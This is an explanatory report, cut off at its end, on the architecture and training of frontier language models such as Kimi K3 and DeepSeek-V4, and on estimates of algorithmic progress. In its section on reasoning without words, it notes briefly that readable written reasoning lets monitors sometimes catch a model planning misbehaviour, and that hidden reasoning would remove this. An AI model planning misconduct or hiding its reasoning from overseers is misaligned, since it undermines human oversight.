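OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose very little about the designs of their strongest models, but Google has described several Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers, and OpenAI used the same basic design for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss figures for their main models, which they could do only because those models assign probabilities to text. The 93-day gap suggests that a modified transformer is enough to get close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that the leaders use one.

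### Mixture of experts

The feed-forward blocks in a mixture-of-experts layer are called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. When the token "chocolate" reaches such a layer in K3, the layer does the following:

1. A small component called the router compares the token's vector with a learned vector for each of the 896 experts, which gives 896 scores.
2. The router selects 16 experts on the basis of these scores.
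3. The layer compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and passes it through each selected expert.
4. It blends the 16 results, expands the blend to full length and adds the output of the two shared experts, which process every token.

The router and the experts learn together during training, without anyone assigning a subject to each expert. The resulting division of labour often makes little sense to a person.

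Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts, based on the figures in its model card. Each expert has three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, this comes to 2.72 trillion. Each token uses only 16 experts per layer, which hold 48.6 billion parameters across all the layers. Attention, the shared experts and everything else add about 55 billion, so each token uses 104 billion parameters in total, or 3.7% of the model. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, each token would take about 27 times as much computation.

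All the experts must stay in memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is more than seventeen H100 chips can hold. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. Mixture of experts therefore suits companies that serve many users at once and can keep all those chips busy.

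The router can also choose a few experts too often early in training, a problem that a plain feed-forward block doesn't have. Those experts then get most of the training and are chosen even more often, while the rest learn little. The chips that hold the most-used experts also become overloaded. K3 counters this by using the distribution of the router's scores to set how many tokens each expert receives. DeepSeek's largest V4 model avoids the problem in its first three layers by choosing experts with a fixed formula based on the token's number in the vocabulary.

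### Why long texts are expensive

In full attention, every token compares its query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. "I really like chocolate" has four tokens and takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons. A text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different parameters. GPT-2's longest input requires about 525,000 comparisons per head. K3's longest input is 1,024 times as long and would require 550 billion, about a million times as many.

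A model that writes one token at a time also needs memory to cache the keys and values of earlier tokens, so that it doesn't recompute them at every step. GPT-2 XL's cache takes 300 kibibytes per token. For a million tokens it would fill about 320 gigabytes, four times the memory of an H100, and the hardware would have to read all of it to produce each new token.

Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values. If 96 heads share 8 sets, the cache is one-twelfth the size, but the number of comparisons stays the same. K3's full-attention layers use a related method, multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head.

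Sparse attention reduces the number of tokens that each query draws on. In the 24 layers that Moonshot changed for K3.1 Pro, a small component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. In a text of a million tokens, that is about one position in 500. The indexer makes a new selection for each new token, so a position skipped for one token can still be used for a later one. It still has to score the earlier positions, so part of the work grows with the square of the text's length, but this scoring takes much less computation than full attention.

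DeepSeek-V4 combines sparse attention with compression, using settings that Lockwood gives in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend to the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries, about 8,000 for a million-token text. Both kinds also see the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one. At a million tokens, the largest V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The V4 model's cache is about 2% the size of a common grouped-query design's.

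### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Full attention computes exp(q·kᵢ) for the current query q and every earlier key kᵢ. The exponential ties each query to each key, so the layer has to keep all the keys. Linear attention replaces it with φ(q)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is a simple function applied to the query and the key separately. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the output is then:

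Σ (φ(q)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = φ(q) S, where S = Σ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ vᵢ

Because the table S does not depend on the query, the layer can add each token's contribution to S as the token arrives, then discard that token's key and value. The work per token stays constant however long the text becomes, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

However, facts stored in the same table interfere with each other. Suppose φ leaves keys unchanged, and the layer stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 11 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Its state is 10 × (1, 0) + 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (16.6, 8.8). Reading the state with the first key gives 16.6 instead of 10, and reading it with the second gives 17 instead of 11. Facts whose keys are at right angles would not interfere, but a table with 128 rows has room for only 128 such keys.

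A method called the delta rule reduces the damage. Before storing 11, the layer reads what the state already returns for the second key, which is 6, and adds only the missing 5. The state becomes (13, 4). The second key now returns exactly 11, but storing its value has changed what the first key returns from 10 to 13. That error is smaller than it would be without the delta rule.

State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a state of fixed size. In Mamba-2, the layer multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new token, so old information fades. At a constant factor of 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 0.7% of its original strength after 500 more tokens. The layer computes the factor from the text and can keep it near 1 to preserve earlier material that is likely to matter, but it must set the factor before any later question appears. Baseten points out that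 a single factor fades everything in the state equally. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention in K3, combines the delta rule with fading and gives each channel of the state its own rate.

K3's state has 96 heads in each of 69 layers, and each head holds 128 × 128 numbers, for a total of about 109 million. At two bytes each, they take up 217 megabytes, regardless of the text's length. GPT-2 XL's cache would pass that size after about 700 tokens. A state this small cannot preserve the exact wording of a million tokens, so the model may lose details such as a phone number from an early page.

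Most developers who use such layers therefore build hybrid models, which keep some full-attention layers for exact recall. K3 repeats three linear layers and one full-attention layer, and SemiAnalysis lists one more full-attention layer at the end, bringing full attention to 26% of the layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the median share of full-attention layers is a quarter among seven models from 2026, including K3. Its prediction of a narrow range predates K3, whose share is slightly above that range. The agreement is weak evidence that a quarter is the best share, because the sample is small and developers copy each other's successful designs.

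Evidence on the quality of hybrids is mixed. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* reports that a smaller model with the same three-to-one pattern beat full attention in like-for-like comparisons on both short and long texts. Baseten says it writes up to six times as fast. But MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid with one full-attention layer in eight in early 2025, then returned to full attention for its M2 model later that year because the hybrid had done worse at complex, multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 has no linear layers either. DeepSeek calls its attention "hybrid", but it mixes two kinds of attention that both have a growing cache.

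### Predicting several tokens at once

DeepSeek-V4 also keeps a method from DeepSeek V3 called multi-token prediction. After reading "I really", the main network predicts "like". During training, a small extra module then takes the main network's internal vector and the correct token "like", and predicts "chocolate". The training program multiplies the module's loss by a small weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. This trains the main network to keep information useful for predicting tokens after the next one.

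A team at Meta led by Fabian Gloeckle tested a related version in 2024, with a model that predicted four tokens at once. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a model of the same size that predicted one token at a time. Small models gained nothing or got worse, so the benefit seems to depend on scale.

When the model is in use, the extra module saves time by drafting the token after next. The main network checks this draft in the same pass in which it predicts a further token. Checking adds little time because a transformer can process several known tokens in parallel. If the main network accepts the draft, the pass yields two tokens. Otherwise, the program discards the draft. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that V3 accepted 85 to 90% of drafts and wrote 1.8 times as fast. With a suitable rule for accepting drafts, each possible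 text has exactly the same probability as if the model had written one token at a time.

### Filling in masked text

Text diffusion models change the order of writing as well as its speed. To train one, the developer takes an existing text and hides a random share of its tokens, from almost none to all of them. "I really like chocolate" might become "I ▢ like ▢". The network uses the tokens on both sides of each gap to assign probabilities to the missing ones. To write a new text, the program starts with only gaps, has the network fill them all, keeps the most probable tokens, and hides the rest again, repeating until no gaps remain. If it keeps four tokens per step, a 256-token text takes 64 passes through the network instead of 256.

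Filling several gaps at once can produce combinations that make no sense. Suppose "She flew to ▢ ▢" should end in "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A network that fills both gaps independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A left-to-right model avoids this because it predicts the second word based on the first. Filling the gaps over more steps makes the problem less common but gives up some of the speed.

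In February 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues in China released LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. It was also less prone to the reversal curse. Given a line of a well-known Chinese poem, GPT-4o was much better at naming the next line than the previous one. LLaDA named the previous line almost as well as the next, and did so better than GPT-4o.

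The clearest advantage of diffusion is speed. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote 1,479 tokens a second in May 2025, compared with about 62 for K3 at its launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. However, K3 is surely a far larger model. Gemini Diffusion was about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models, on programming tests, but it scored 40% on graduate-level science questions against Flash-Lite's 57%. Ant Group scaled diffusion up to 100 billion parameters in late 2025 by converting a model that had first learned to predict text from left to right.

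Diffusion may become more attractive if developers run short of text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that diffusion models overtake left-to-right models when both train on a small collection of text many times with plenty of compute. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same text gives the model a new prediction task. These experiments used small models. K3 and DeepSeek-V4 still generate text from left to right.

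### Reasoning without words

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as tokens, which hold far less information than the models' internal vectors. With 160,000 possible tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits. K3's internal vector for the same position has 7,168 numbers, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. When K3 processes a later token, each layer can use the numbers that the layer before it produced for earlier tokens. But a result computed in the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token.

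Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta removed this restriction in 2024 with Coconut, a system in which they trained GPT-2 to feed its final internal vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Coconut scored 97% on a logic test that required searching through many possible chains of inference, compared with 78% for written reasoning. On school maths problems, it scored 34% and written reasoning scored 43%. A vector can represent several options at once, which helps with search, but definite written steps seem to have helped more with the maths.

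Looped models do more reasoning per token by passing each token through the same layers repeatedly. In early 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters whose central four layers typically run 32 times. More repetitions improved its answers on reasoning problems, up to a point. ByteDance's Ouro models, released that October, run all their layers four times. The version with 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so looping mainly saved memory. Both models are much smaller than K3.

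Arguably, reinforcement learning will push developers towards hidden reasoning. In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can process all its positions at once. With hidden reasoning, the network passes its final vector on to the next token, so it has to finish each position before starting the next. That makes pretraining on trillions of tokens very slow. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its answer one token at a time anyway. Suppose hidden reasoning makes pretraining ten times slower and leaves reinforcement learning unaffected. If pretraining originally took up 90% of the training time, the total becomes 9.1 times as long, compared with 1.9 times if it took up 10%. Developers could also pretrain an ordinary transformer and add the hidden channel afterwards, which would avoid most of the delay.

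Reinforcement learning still gains more from parallel processing than the argument implies. Once a model has finished an answer, the training program goes back over it to adjust the parameters, and an ordinary transformer can process all the answer's tokens at once in that step. Pretraining also gives written reasoning an advantage, because the training text contains many examples of people reasoning in words and none of models reasoning in vectors. Developers have another reason to keep written reasoning, since people and monitoring software can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't.

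K3.1 Pro gives limited evidence on whether heavier reinforcement learning changes network design. Moonshot greatly increased its reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and its main change to the attention layers was to make some of them sparse. But Moonshot was building on a finished model, which limited what it could change, so a model designed from the start for heavy reinforcement learning would be better evidence. Developers who wanted hidden reasoning would also lose the ability to read it. There is real pressure towards hidden reasoning, but no published result yet shows a gain large enough to make that loss look worthwhile at the frontier.

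### When a transformer stops being one

DeepSeek's researchers write that V4 retains the transformer architecture, and many people would say the same of K3. Both models still alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. On this view, the transformer is a framework in which developers can replace any part as long as some layers still use attention, and K3 qualifies because it has 24 full-attention layers.

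The argument against calling Kimi K3 a transformer is that most of its layers work like the older designs transformers replaced, so the name hides the biggest change. Recurrent networks kept a fixed-size state, which the original transformer replaced entirely with attention in 2017. K3 brings such a state back in 69 of its 93 layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes adapting LMSYS's software to run the model, reports that K3's design departs from convention almost everywhere the software makes assumptions.

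The first answer matches how engineers use the word "transformer", but it sets no minimum share of full attention. A developer could lower that share from a quarter to a tenth and then to a single layer, and the model would still count as a transformer. Anyone who bets on the transformer's survival needs a more precise rule. Even a precise rule would not settle whether a model is a next-token predictor, since LLaDA is a fairly ordinary transformer that fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.

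## How much of past progress came from new designs

Kimi K3 differs from GPT-2 in almost every part, but Moonshot also made it about 1,900 times larger and trained it on far more text, so its abilities are weak evidence that new designs drive progress. To separate the effects of design, data and scale, researchers measure each improvement by how much training compute it saves.

### Gains that stay fixed and gains that grow

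The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old design needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 3 and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. A developer who trains the new design with the same amount of compute as before gets the loss that the old design would have reached with three times as much.

The gain may be 3 at every scale, or it may depend on how much compute the developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a growing gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network that was the leading design for language before 2017. For both designs, the reducible loss, meaning the part above the level that no model could beat, fell as a power of training compute C:

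transformer: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.093

LSTM: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.067

Ten times the compute removes 19% of the transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match that 19% reduction, because 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its own compute.

When a design's advantage grows with compute, it is hard to tell how fast people are finding new ideas. Byrnes (2026), in the LessWrong essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. Measured against LSTMs, their methods would seem to improve every year, although nobody had invented anything since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts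 models would gain about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

AI companies may largely avoid this illusion in their own figures. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that they measure progress every few months, so their baseline is always recent. Published estimates, by contrast, often go back a decade.

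### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate: the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper texts. They fitted a version of the scaling formula in which each parameter and each token of training text becomes more effective every year.

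If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the gain would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation because they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also estimated that the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale still contributed more than better methods did.

The estimate doesn't show which inventions produced the gain. The transformer's estimated contribution was 7.2-fold, but the confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7. The method also couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, because either one lets a model reach the same loss with less compute.

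### Taking the transformer apart

To find out what made up the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They built a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and the usual components of 2023, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step from after each block to before it. This step keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, gave a gain of 1.67, a newer way of encoding position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for shrinking the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

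These gains also overlap. If they multiplied, the modern transformer would have a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM at this loss, including the gain from switching designs. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the original transformer, the predicted advantage was 3.55-fold and the measured one was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare ablation to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the Model T did because its other parts were built for a different engine. An ablation can similarly make a component look more valuable than it was when developers first adopted it.

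Estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers brought the total gain to about 76-fold. That is still a small fraction of 22,000-fold, so the researchers looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a lower loss. Returning the transformer's main components to their 2017 versions barely slowed its improvement with scale.

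The other growing gain came from switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's for dividing compute between model size and training text. The team calculated this gain without training models, by assuming Hoffmann's formula was correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. The table gives their results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the budget of a typical notable model in 2023.

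| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes to the transformer | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two large shifts make up 88% of the total, but only one of these, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, replaced the network design.

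The figure of 352 is a projection far beyond the experiments. The team trained a transformer with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the projection. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. LSTMs might also improve faster with better settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

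The table counts mixture of experts as a fixed 2-fold gain, but this figure is also uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with scale. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If the true gain were 20-fold, the combined gain from everything in the table except the switch from LSTMs would be about 96-fold. The switch would still be by far the largest gain, but refinements to the transformer would look much more important.

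The list also ends in 2023. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that developers have since adopted dozens of techniques that the ablations left out, such as the Muon optimiser, which the reader estimated gave about a 2-fold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that such methods are important but fall outside the period the paper set out to explain.

Developers are still finding design changes of this size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, small additions that let each token draw directly on the few tokens just before it. An 8-billion-parameter transformer with these layers matched the ordinary version's best score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with about 30% fewer training tokens. That is roughly a 1.4-fold gain, and it showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes. Developers would need six or seven such improvements, with no overlap in their gains,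 to cut training compute tenfold.

### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues, who did not test datasets themselves, cite a September 2026 experiment as a sign that new datasets may matter more than older estimates implied. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experiment used one published model recipe (network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment combined old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP to train each model.

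The researchers compared the results using average scores on ten fairly easy tests. They could not use loss, because a model has an advantage in predicting text that resembles its own training data. Six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and the newest data together gave about a 15-fold gain. As with the ablations, this was less than the individual results suggested, since the separate gains multiply to 44.

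The data had changed a great deal. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

The researchers warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As models, datasets and chip clusters grew, training became unstable, memory ran out and some computations became too slow to be practical. Better normalisation, mixture of experts and sparse attention removed or reduced these obstacles. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the experiment, which ran at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The obstacles barely arise at that smaller scale, so the experiment measures little of the benefit of overcoming them.

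If developers could not have trained GPT-4 with the methods of 2019, part of the improvement that researchers credit to compute is due to the new designs that let them use that much compute. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this part, because the older methods would have no result at that scale to compare with.

The experiment may also overstate the value of data for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested larger models and longer training in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters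 and enough passes over the data.

Large models reached a lower loss when Mohri and colleagues added extra documents with their words in random order. In a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" still occur together, and a large model can learn from that.

They predict that using no filter may become the best choice for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is five times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so filtering should stay useful for years, though its benefit may shrink well before it disappears. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of text to keep rises with compute. At 10²³ FLOP, the predicted best share was the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another.

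Filtering is only one way to improve data. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to perform, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Alibaba's Qwen3 fits this account. It does far better on tests than Meta's Llama 2, which is almost two years older and has a similar design. But Qwen3 also trained on about eighteen times as much text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

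Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce especially large gains. Ho's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, while using 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it is less clearly a way to create new ones.

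### Compute at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed the test scores and training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, instead of running new experiments. It divided the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, among four sources: compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model.

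At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2, the best model at the start of the period, scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 84.6%. This is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. According to the fitted model, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's methods 0.3. Effects specific to each model subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 scored higher than the fitted model predicts and GPT-4.5 scored lower.

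These figures depend on an estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, nearly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. That estimate is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out later. If the true number were a tenth as large, compute's contribution under the same formula would be 2.1 instead of 2.9, but it would still be the largest. GPT-4.5 would also no longer fall short of its predicted score. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was only roughly estimated, scale remained the main source of frontier gains.

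Shared progress was a 7.5-fold gain in less than two years, or about threefold a year. Nearly all of it came between the first and second of the study's three periods, so progress was less steady than the yearly rate suggests. Shared progress includes better text and better training as well as better design.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the large developers, the compute used by the smallest model to score 15% on the test fell by a factor of 50 over the period. The smallest at the end was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by cutting down a larger model and retraining the rest, so its compute figure omits most of the compute that went into it. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text, so much of the advantage probably came from data. Even within a single company, some models were about 40 times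 as efficient as others.

The finding about the frontier may not hold for the period after the study. The study excluded reasoning models, and its data ended before releases such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the estimates measure different changes. The 352-fold gain in the reconstruction compares transformers with earlier designs. The September experiment starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest design change. Its figure of 3.7 for recipes covers only refinements, and is not far from the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues give for changes within the transformer.

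The share of progress attributed to new designs also depends on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used loss on a fixed set of texts, which Byrnes points out better training data does little to improve. A model trained on science textbooks may answer exam questions much better without being any better at predicting an average Wikipedia article. Measuring progress by test scores therefore attributes more of it to data. Test scores also rise when developers train for the tests, which is hard to distinguish from a real improvement.

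Small experiments understate the benefit of designs whose advantage grows with compute and overstate the benefit of data filters whose advantage shrinks. An experiment like the one from September, run with a thousand times the compute, might therefore give a very different ratio of design gains to data gains.

The overall rate is very uncertain. The estimates of yearly gains in Ho's review have error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own guess for all stages of training together is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho also accepts that the 2024 study wrongly treated all companies as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this might make the yearly rate of growth as much as nine times slower.

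A tenfold gain every year would be difficult to explain by new designs alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate there would be a million-fold gain between two fairly similar transformers. Ho thinks that better data and a few gains that grow with scale explain most of it, but doubts that they fully account for it. Gains that grow with scale cannot explain the year before the review, when models improved without much growth in training compute, so better data is a better explanation for that year.

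Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, have improved training efficiency perhaps tenfold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and more efficient software for 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

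None of these studies covers the latest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. A new design, better data or larger training runs could have caused the faster decline, and the loss figures alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

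### One replacement and many refinements

AI has improved enormously since 2017 without replacing the transformer. More compute and better text produced most of the measured gains in pretraining, and reinforcement learning later added gains that these studies mostly leave out. This supports the forecast that capability can keep growing within the current design. It also suggests that growth depends on text and chips, which may both run short. If compute grows more slowly, the gains that depend on scale will slow too.

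The one replacement that occurred, of LSTMs by transformers, brought a larger gain than all the smaller design changes that researchers have measured. A single case cannot show how often such replacements happen, but it shows that years of small refinements are poor evidence that no better design exists. An equally important successor could be easy to overlook in small tests. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was under tenfold in the smallest comparisons and reached the hundreds only in the projection to large runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the milder example of multi-query attention, the forerunner of grouped-query attention. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable once models were large enough for memory to be a serious constraint.

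The switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest change in network design on record, kept the same kind of output and the same training objective, since LSTM language models also predicted the next token. A successor to the transformer could keep both too.

The record is much less informative about systems that do not predict text. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss cannot be calculated for a system that assigns no probabilities to text. The studies that used test scores included only language models, so they could not have detected even a large advantage from abandoning prediction.

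## Whether reinforcement learning ends pure prediction

The studies of past progress mostly leave out reinforcement learning, which every leading model now depends on. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so something else probably contributed.

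### Learning from ratings and from checkers

Training from human feedback, the older method, has two stages, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In the first, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and in the usual version, an answer that scores 2 points more than another has an 88% chance of being the one a person prefers. In the second, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

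The reward therefore comes from a predictor of human opinion, which can't be more reliable than the opinions it predicts. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In a popular version called GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, one round goes like this:

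1. The model writes several answers to a problem, say eight, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in a right answer becomes more likely in its place, and every token in a wrong answer less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

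If all eight answers are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, this happens in 92% of rounds.

Pretraining also makes tokens more likely in their context, but it gives every token the same weight. In reinforcement learning, a token's weight can be negative, and each update to the model changes the text it will learn from next.

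Reinforcement learning also gets much less information from each token than pretraining does. A check on a 10,000-token answer yields at most one bit, right or wrong. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens at a loss of 1.9 nats per token carry about 27,000 bits of surprise, though much of that concerns arbitrary choices of wording. Right-or-wrong checks alone seem unlikely to be able to teach a network English.

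### Written reasoning as computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it outputs a token. If Kimi K3 has to answer immediately, it has the same 93 layers for a hard integral as for an easy sum. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of working, each can build on the ones before, so the chain of computation behind the answer can be up to 93,000 layers long. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model can write down 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and then it only has to add them.

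In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that may write a number of intermediate tokens polynomial in the length of the problem can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Without intermediate tokens, transformers are limited to a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training still has to find them.

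Reinforcement learning can lead a pretrained model to reason at length without being shown how. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained directly from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without any demonstrations of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The training didn't reward length itself, but longer working led to more right answers.

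Developers seldom disclose how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's figures for training R1 add up to about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the total for V3, the model it was built on. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that training V3.2 after pretraining took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The published shares have risen quickly, but any figure for the strongest models of late 2026 would be a guess.

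### The original prediction, reweighted

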